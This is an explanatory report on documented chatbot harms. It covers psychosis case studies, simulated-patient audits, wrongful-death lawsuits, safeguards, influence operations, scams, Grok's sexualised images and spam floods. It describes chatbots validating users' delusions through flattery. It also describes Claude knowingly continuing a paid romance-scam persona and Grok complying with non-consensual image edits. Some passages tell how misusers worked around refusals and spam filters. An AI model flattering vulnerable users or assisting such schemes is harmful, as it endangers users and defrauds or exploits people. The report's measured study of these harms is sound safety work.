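"AI psychosis" is a label from the media and medical literature, not an established diagnosis. The first evidence for it came from case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. They attribute the episode itself to drugs. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations after a week without sleep. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she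 had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and cold symptoms, and her doctors investigated physical causes.

It is hard to tell cause from effect in such cases. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and will probably do some of that talking to a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be a symptom of the episode, a reason it got worse, or both.

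*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases more systematically. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, 73 had notes with a relevant mention of AI. The researchers judged from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of these patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

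Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who had used chatbots for unrelated purposes. People at the start of a psychotic illness may therefore be especially vulnerable. But 24 of the 28 had previously been psychiatric outpatients, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

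The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the records. Bergson and colleagues write that this is in line with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a week. The true number at Vanderbilt could be much higher, because a case appears only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. It could also be lower, if clinicians recorded chatbot use that had no effect on the patient.

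Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A more sycophantic model may have done more harm, but ChatGPT's audience also grew several times over in the same period, and doctors probably became more likely to ask about its use.

### Tests with simulated patients

Researchers can use an AI model to simulate patients when a trial on real patients would be unethical. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this method to test nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with something risky. Each simulated user talked to each model three times,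 for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The models did worst with simulated psychosis and mania, and their replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still better than any other model's in the original test. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except at xAI.

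The audit tested the proposed feedback loop directly by replacing the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unedited copy of the same conversation, and the difference was still there five exchanges later. So a concerning reply makes further ones more likely.

The study doesn't show how often real users get such replies, because the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures and the researchers reached the models through developers' interfaces, without the extra safeguards of the public apps. Clinicians' ratings agreed only moderately with the automated ones, though the clinicians agreed even less with each other. The senior researcher works for Microsoft and the lead researcher is a paid consultant to the company, whose own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine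 tested. The biggest limitation for this subject is that conversations lasted at most ten exchanges and the users were simulated, so the study couldn't measure effects such as losing sleep or no longer seeing friends.

### Evidence of benefit

Many people turn to chatbots because they can't get help elsewhere. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite figures showing that half of all countries have 13 or fewer mental health workers per 100,000 people. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that a quarter to a half of people use chatbots for mental health, depending on the survey.

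The best evidence that AI can help mental health comes from products built for that purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which university students who used a well-being app called Flourish had more positive feelings than a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among app users. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that two older products, Woebot and Wysa, may help with depression and anxiety.

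Results for AI companions are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) lists a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Without being asked about suicide, 30 of them wrote that the app had stopped them from thinking about it. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone the app had failed. The paper also lists a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes trials in which researchers adjusted a model's internal representations to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Zhao and colleagues count this among the studies that found limited evidence of any change in well-being.

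Nobody has a good estimate of whether general-purpose chatbots help more people in crisis than they harm. Suppose that ChatGPT helps 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week and harms 0.1%. It would then help 12,000 people and harm 1,200. Every lawsuit would come from the people it harmed, so the lawsuits might look the same if the percentages were reversed.

### The lawsuits

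Most of what the public knows about individual cases comes from legal complaints, which plaintiffs' lawyers write to persuade a court. OpenAI disputes important parts of them.

In an earlier case against another company, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, and that the judge was not prepared to hold that its output is protected speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

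Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed on 26 August 2025, as the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. OpenAI answered in November that his death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. ThePrint quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as objecting that OpenAI was even blaming Raine for breaking its terms of use.

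Both sides could be right about the 100 referrals. A test that scores one reply at a time would count each referral as a success, even if the conversation then continued as before.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits accused ChatGPT of driving people to suicide and harmful delusions even when those people had no earlier mental health problems. The first eight cases, including *Raine*, concerned the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, about the 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, blames design choices: memory of past conversations, mirroring of the user's emotions, flattery, and follow-up questions that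 prolong a chat. Researchers suspect much the same features, but Tech Justice Law represents the family, and no court has tested the claim.

One set of cases involves harm to someone other than the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. His own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the one brought by her estate, but he refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that encouraging violence towards others and encouraging self-harm are not necessarily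 the same question. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one judge could manage them together. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". The wording matters because the strictest liability rules apply to products, and American courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product or a service.

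Google now faces a similar claim. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines, says that in March it filed the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, on behalf of the father of a 36-year-old Florida man. By late July, lawyers were telling the California judge that the two dozen cases against OpenAI could grow to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit filed in July by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions.

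The latest filings are three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on 16 October 2026. The father of Mathias Habib alleges that over three months of philosophical conversation ChatGPT convinced his son, a healthy 15-year-old, that life was suffering, and that this led to his suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. If the facts in the Habib complaint are right, Mathias may only have discussed, at length, ideas that many teenagers find in books, without asking for dangerous information that could have triggered a safeguard.

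As far as is publicly known, no court has found that a general-purpose chatbot caused a user's death or psychosis. The complaints are also a poor sample of the people affected. Lawyers choose cases they think they can win, and a client with no psychiatric history is easier to represent than one with a long history. That may be why the lawsuits focus on previously healthy people, while most of the patients at Vanderbilt had been in treatment before.

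### Safeguards and their results

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, soon after the Raine suit. They let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert parents if the company thinks the teenager may be in distress. The company also added reminders to take breaks, easier access to helplines, and a system that passes sensitive conversations to safer models. In October it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The table shows the results OpenAI published for the update. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

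| Type of conversation | Poor answers, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated test, August | Acceptable answers in automated test, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the remaining failure rate of 3–9% does not apply to ordinary use. It estimated that poor answers in ordinary use had fallen by 65–80%, and that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. The automated scores are probably too high, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train and grade the model. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement, even though they compared GPT-5 with an older model. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about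 what counted as a good answer.

A simulation study cited by Bergson and colleagues gives some outside support for the improvement. It found that GPT-4o did especially badly in long conversations and that the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. But all of these results describe what chatbots write. There is still no figure showing whether fewer users come to harm, which matters most.

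Protections for minors depend heavily on knowing who is a minor. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up, and a teenager can avoid them by using another account. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so it could apply stricter settings to those it thinks are under 18. Character.AI had gone further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break.

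OpenAI announced in March 2026 that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support (Pinkston, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Mental Health Safeguards Amid Consolidated California Lawsuits*). Alerts like these could save lives, but they could also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot, particularly teenagers whose trouble is with their parents.

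### Did developers test for harm that builds up?

Developers anticipated early that chatbots could endanger suicidal users, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 for part of this risk before release. But those tests scored individual answers, so they would have missed despair that emerged over three months.

OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024 and published its trial with MIT in March 2025. It did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025, two months after the first lawsuit. It added mental health emergencies other than suicide to those tests at the same time.

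No developer is known to have described chatbots reinforcing delusions before doctors and journalists began to report it. But in 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he argued that the conversations seem real and that the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia. He put less weight on sycophancy, the factor most researchers now suspect, but his warning was specific enough that a developer could have built a test around it.

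The newer tests are better, but they still cover a conversation rather than months of use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift towards a crisis over days or weeks, and that testers should therefore follow the whole course of an interaction. Testers could do part of this fairly easily by simulating a user who sends months' worth of messages in an afternoon, with the chatbot's memory switched on, and checking whether its replies deteriorate. But finding out whether people become lonelier requires studying real people for weeks. The trial with MIT followed 981 people for 28 days, and OpenAI could have run a similar one on a new model before releasing it to everyone.

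## How do people use chatbots to harm others?

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), published nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, compares the misuse the company had feared with the misuse it encountered during almost two years of selling access to GPT-3 and related models. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which someone tries to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. Its rules and detection systems focused on misleading political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, malware. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes. Some sent spam advertising dubious medical products, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be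 less common.

One of OpenAI's early safeguards limited how much text GPT-3 would produce at a time. OpenAI expected propagandists to want long texts because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. That makes sense, because an advertisement for a fake remedy is short, and anyone who wants a long article can ask for it in pieces. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

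OpenAI learned these lessons from businesses and programmers building products on GPT-3, whose plans it reviewed. It did not review how the millions of people who later opened ChatGPT accounts planned to use it. The post gave no count for each kind of misuse. OpenAI said it hoped to share statistics that year, but its regular threat reports, which describe the accounts it has banned and why, began only in February 2024.

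### Influence operations in the 2024 elections

Voters in more than 50 countries went to the polls in 2024, and many people expected AI to flood them with propaganda. In May, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. BTW Media's *OpenAI thwarts 5 covert influence operations using AI models* says their subjects included the Indian elections and politics in Europe and the United States. OpenAI rated none of the operations above two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, and it said none of their election content had gone viral or built a lasting audience.

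A company has an interest in reporting that its product did little damage, but outside researchers reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections that Wired magazine had collected, and judged that half weren't meant to deceive. A candidate might use AI to translate a speech, for example. Much of the deceptive material could have been made cheaply without AI.

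The best-known American case of AI being used to deceive voters involved voice cloning rather than a chatbot. In January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. Safeguards on image generation probably helped later that year. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the November election.

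The propaganda operations lacked readers in 2024, but their text was probably persuasive enough. In an experiment with about 8,200 Americans, Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared real propaganda articles with versions that GPT-3 had written on the same themes. About 47% of people who read the originals agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions and 24% of those who read neither. So even a model from 2020 could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as the originals.

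### Influence operations in 2026

The reach of posts written by a chatbot can depend heavily on how many followers the posting account has. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

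OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian operation and one Iranian one. The table gives the companies' own ratings for some of these cases.

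| Operation | What the chatbot did | Known audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy | Wrote short comments and drew cartoons | Little or none | 1 |
| About 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little | 2 |
| A commercial platform targeting Malaysian voters | Helped build software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of real readers | 2 |
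| Rybar | Wrote posts and comments | Up to 150,000 views for one post | High 3 |
| Russian operation in Africa | Wrote articles, many under the name of an apparently invented academic | African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts and staff contracts | Daily broadcasts on a local station | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Wrote articles for news sites | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, with few reactions | 4 |
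| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Wrote internal reports and fake leaked documents | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

OpenAI had also exposed a fake Israel-based think tank run from Russia. It was elaborate, with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says it seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

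The Latin American operation was the most successful of these. Its operators ran a supposed research institute called the Social Research Center, with an invented leader named "Mia Clark". *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* (Johnson, 2026) describes a faked recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of what the center published seems to have been original research by local employees who had no idea they were working for Russians. A chatbot safeguard could not have blocked that research, because people wrote it themselves.

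Johnson writes that these were the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported. This slightly understates the earlier cases, since OpenAI had rated two operations at the low end of category four in February. But OpenAI puts most of its cases in category one or two, and it had not rated one category five before.

The ratings also cast some doubt on OpenAI's view in 2022 that short posts might matter most. Comments and cartoons are at the bottom of the table, and the cases near the top mostly involved articles or broadcasts. But the scale gives higher ratings to any operation that gets into the mainstream media, whether or not anyone believes it, so it would rank articles highly anyway. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether the campaigns change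 public opinion.

OpenAI anticipated influence operations better than any other misuse. It named the risk in 2019 and tested part of it in GPT-3. It also trained its models to refuse some requests, with limited effect. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found videos from the campaign, none with more than four views.

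Reports like that one help investigators. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, explains that Russian operatives used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses, which let OpenAI link Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. A chatbot company can see an operation's plans, wage scales and complaints about staff, while a social network usually sees propaganda only after someone has posted it. But investigators get this evidence only when an operation is careless enough to use a foreign company's servers. The Chinese user's reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and models that they ran on their own machines.

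### Surveillance and harassment

Some state users target individuals rather than the public. The same Chinese user described a catalogue of more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. In one 2023 case, operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, which OpenAI could partly confirm from public posts. Anthropic found an operator in the Central African Republic who kept files on opposition politicians and asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to accusations from anonymous sources.

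Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that one Chinese state security bureau wrote an internal manual on using AI for surveillance. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. But a government with too few officers to watch every critic has to choose the most important ones, and cheaper surveillance lets it watch the others too. DeepMind's researchers listed this risk in 2021.

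### Scams

Fraud does the most easily measured damage of any misuse, but it is hard to say how much of it involves chatbots. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded losses of almost $21 billion in 2025. About 22,000 of its roughly one million complaints mentioned AI, and those victims lost about $890 million, or 4% of the total. The AI figure includes fraud using cloned voices and faked videos as well as text. It is probably too low, because victims may never learn that they were messaging a chatbot.

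The most dramatic cases of fraud involve AI voice and video tools. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the company's finance chief and other colleagues. A general-purpose chatbot couldn't have produced those fakes, but fraudsters use chatbots for the duller work of writing to people, translating their replies and keeping the conversation going.

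OpenAI divides scams into three stages. The scammer makes contact (the "ping"), stirs up an emotion such as love or fear (the "zing"), and asks for money (the "sting"). One network, very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human scammers took over with ChatGPT's help. The scammers had victims pay for a series of "tasks" and then demanded a larger final payment. A second network, also probably Cambodian, posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to scams, and charged them an upfront fee.

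OpenAI estimates that the dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to their managers. OpenAI could say only that individual victims of the second network may have lost thousands of dollars.

Anthropic found a much larger dating operation, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 such profiles exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. The studio paid real people to handle video calls so suspicious users would think the profiles were genuine.

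Claude's safeguards failed almost completely in this case. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that the user was paying for what they thought was a person. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Someone who read only one of these chats might not have objected either, but in those few cases Claude had enough information to stop.

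Two experiments suggest that chatbots are good at scamming people. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked the link in a generic email, compared with 54% for emails personalised by human experts and 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat for a week with both a human and an AI, in a test modelled on romance scams. When their chat partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% agreed for the AI and 18% for the human. This second experiment was small, and its human operators weren't professional criminals. The researchers also ran romance-scam conversations through commercial safety filters, which flagged none of them.

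Developers had identified fraud as a risk, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on phishing emails before release. Chatbots refuse blatant requests, but a request for a warm message to a lonely man looks harmless even when it comes from a scammer.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This comparison is weak evidence about the balance of harm, because one scammer's message can go to thousands of people, who each have to check it separately.

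### Sexualised images of real people

At the end of December 2025, people began using Grok, a mainstream chatbot, to fake sexual images of others, as they were already doing with open models. Grok, which xAI has built into the social network X, had just become easier to use for editing pictures that other people had posted. Users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to show them in bikinis, in underwear or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, where the person in the photograph could see them.

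The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, and it couldn't tell which images showed real people who had not agreed. The New York Times used a narrower measure and counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both figures are far larger than in any earlier case involving a chatbot. They also far exceed the 316 incidents of sexualised depiction in Jiao and colleagues' count of harms to children, but an incident database could record the whole Grok episode as one entry.

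Governments responded faster than they usually do. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general followed that week, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which a spokesperson for the British prime minister called insulting to victims. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Within days, Reuters began testing this with photographs of its own reporters. Grok still complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, even though the testers often said the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

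xAI's competitors had safeguards. By the standard of the first section, one of them had also named this harm more than three years earlier, and xAI had seen a version of it in its own product. In an April 2022 document on the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI called the harassment and exploitation of individuals a principal concern for such tools. It gave the example of changing the clothes in someone's photograph, and added that other editing software could do similar things, but more slowly, on a smaller scale and for fewer people. OpenAI at first rejected uploaded pictures of realistic faces. xAI's own rules already banned pornographic images of real people, and in August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool would undress a celebrity without being asked to.

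### Floods of text

Some people harm others by sending too much material made with chatbots. They usually want a small fee or some attention, and they may not think they are harming anyone.

Neil Clarke edits *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine that pays writers by the word and reads stories from anyone. On 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, he stopped accepting submissions. About 500 of the 1,200 stories that arrived that month were machine-written. Most were bad, and Clarke thought many senders had learned about the magazine from people offering tips for making easy money with AI. He reopened in March, but he and his staff have had to filter submissions ever since. New writers would suffer most if magazines accepted work only from people they already know.

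Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Users had posted thousands of them. The site's moderators said the answers were often wrong but looked right, so an expert had to read each one closely. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on the site fell by about a quarter within six months, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use. Most of the people who left had presumably started asking ChatGPT instead, which is convenient for them but leaves fewer public answers for everyone else.

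Bug-report schemes pay strangers to find security flaws in software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used file-transfer program, had run one since 2019 and paid out more than $100,000. By mid-2025 he judged that about a fifth of reports were AI-written rubbish, and only about one in twenty of that year's reports described a real flaw. Each report could take three or four members of his security team half an hour or more. He ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send bad reports.

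Better models have since changed the problem. In the spring of 2026, Stenberg said he was getting fewer worthless reports and a great many good ones, and was spending hours a day on them. These reports have made curl safer, but even valid reports can overwhelm a small team.

In each case, the recipient spends minutes or hours on something that took the sender seconds. When OpenAI argued in 2020 that propagandists couldn't easily scale up, it assumed that the sender would weed out the gibberish, but the people who flooded *Clarkesworld* with submissions left that to the editor.

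Commercial spammers do the same thing on purpose. A program called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each website it contacted, so that filters looking for repeated text would miss the spam. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that this went unnoticed for four months, until the security company SentinelOne told OpenAI, which closed the account.

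OpenAI had warned of spam in 2019, and The Decoder predicted machine-written blogs and comment spam when ChatGPT came out. No developer is known to have warned editors or volunteer programmers specifically. It is also unclear which requests a chatbot could have refused, because asking for a short story about a spaceship is legitimate. A watermark, which OpenAI had developed but not released, might have helped editors more than any refusal, at least until the senders learned to remove it.

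### Would it have happened anyway?

Propaganda, fraud, doctored photographs and spam are all much older than chatbots. OpenAI says that most of the bad actors it catches use AI to speed up old methods and have not gained new abilities. Its February report supports this with the two posts that had very different numbers of views. The campaign against Takaichi, which continued after a refusal, is further evidence. If a determined group can always use another tool, neither one company's chatbot nor its safeguards change the amount of harm much.

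This argument is strongest for governments, which have staff and money, and weaker for people who were held back by cost. Suppose it takes a scammer 50 cents' worth of labour to write to a stranger, one stranger in 5,000 pays, and the average victim loses $1,000. Each message earns 20 cents on average and costs 50, so the scammer doesn't bother. If a chatbot cuts the cost to two cents, each message makes an average profit of 18 cents, and it becomes worth writing to everyone. More people are then scammed, even though the scammer hasn't learned to do anything new.

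Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked propaganda site that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023 to rewrite news articles. Its daily output more than doubled, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. In its 2026 report on crypto crime, the blockchain firm Chainalysis found that scam operations that had bought AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those that had not. This is much weaker evidence of chatbots' effect, because larger gangs can afford more tools, and the tools included face-swapping software as well as chatbots.

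The timing of the floods is stronger evidence that chatbots contributed to them. People could always have sent *Clarkesworld* hundreds of bad stories, but they would have had to write or steal them first, and few did. A skilled person could have made any of Grok's images with photo-editing software in an hour, but Grok let users make one by typing a sentence, and the number of images rose into the millions within days.

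The Takaichi case is therefore weaker evidence about safeguards in general than it seems. A refusal may do little to stop a police force with its own models, but it could still stop a bored teenager who would have to find, install and learn another tool.

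## Which predicted harms have been rare, slow or hard to see?

Developers also predicted harms that are hard to find in the record of public use. The big chatbots seldom produce abusive text, tests for racial bias often find none, and nobody can say how many jobs chatbots have eliminated. A predicted harm may be missing from the record because the forecast was wrong, a safeguard worked, the harm is delayed, or nobody can measure it. Critics who think developers exaggerate tend to assume the forecast was wrong, while developers have an obvious reason to credit their safeguards. Some kinds of evidence can help decide between these explanations.

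| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The forecast was wrong | The harm stays rare even without safeguards, although people have had the time and opportunity to cause it |
| The safeguard worked | The harm appears when someone removes the safeguard, or in similar products that lack it |
| The harm is delayed | Early steps towards it are becoming more common |
| Nobody can measure it | Existing studies would miss a harm of the predicted size |

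More than one explanation can be right. A safeguard might prevent most of a harm while the rest goes unmeasured.

### Abusive language

Before ChatGPT, a common fear was that public chatbots would insult people. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the beginnings of sentences from the web and had software score how abusive their continuations were. The software rated 0.73% of GPT-4's continuations as toxic, compared with 6.48% of GPT-3.5's. Such software makes mistakes. In the system card, OpenAI noted that a filter might pass a love story about a heterosexual couple but flag one with queer characters. The released version of GPT-4 still failed on some requests. When a tester asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not remove, an early version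 suggested euphemisms, and the released version wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people "who follow Judaism".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring ordinary use. Before release, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies. It estimated that about 0.056% of them, or one in 1,800, might break its harassment rules before other safeguards were applied. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates can be badly off.

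Even a rate this low would mean nearly 1.5 million such replies a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. Many of these would presumably have gone to people who had asked for an insult, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone was hurt.

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers in 82% of the conversations involving harassment, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor in every category of these tests, while refusing fewer harmless requests.

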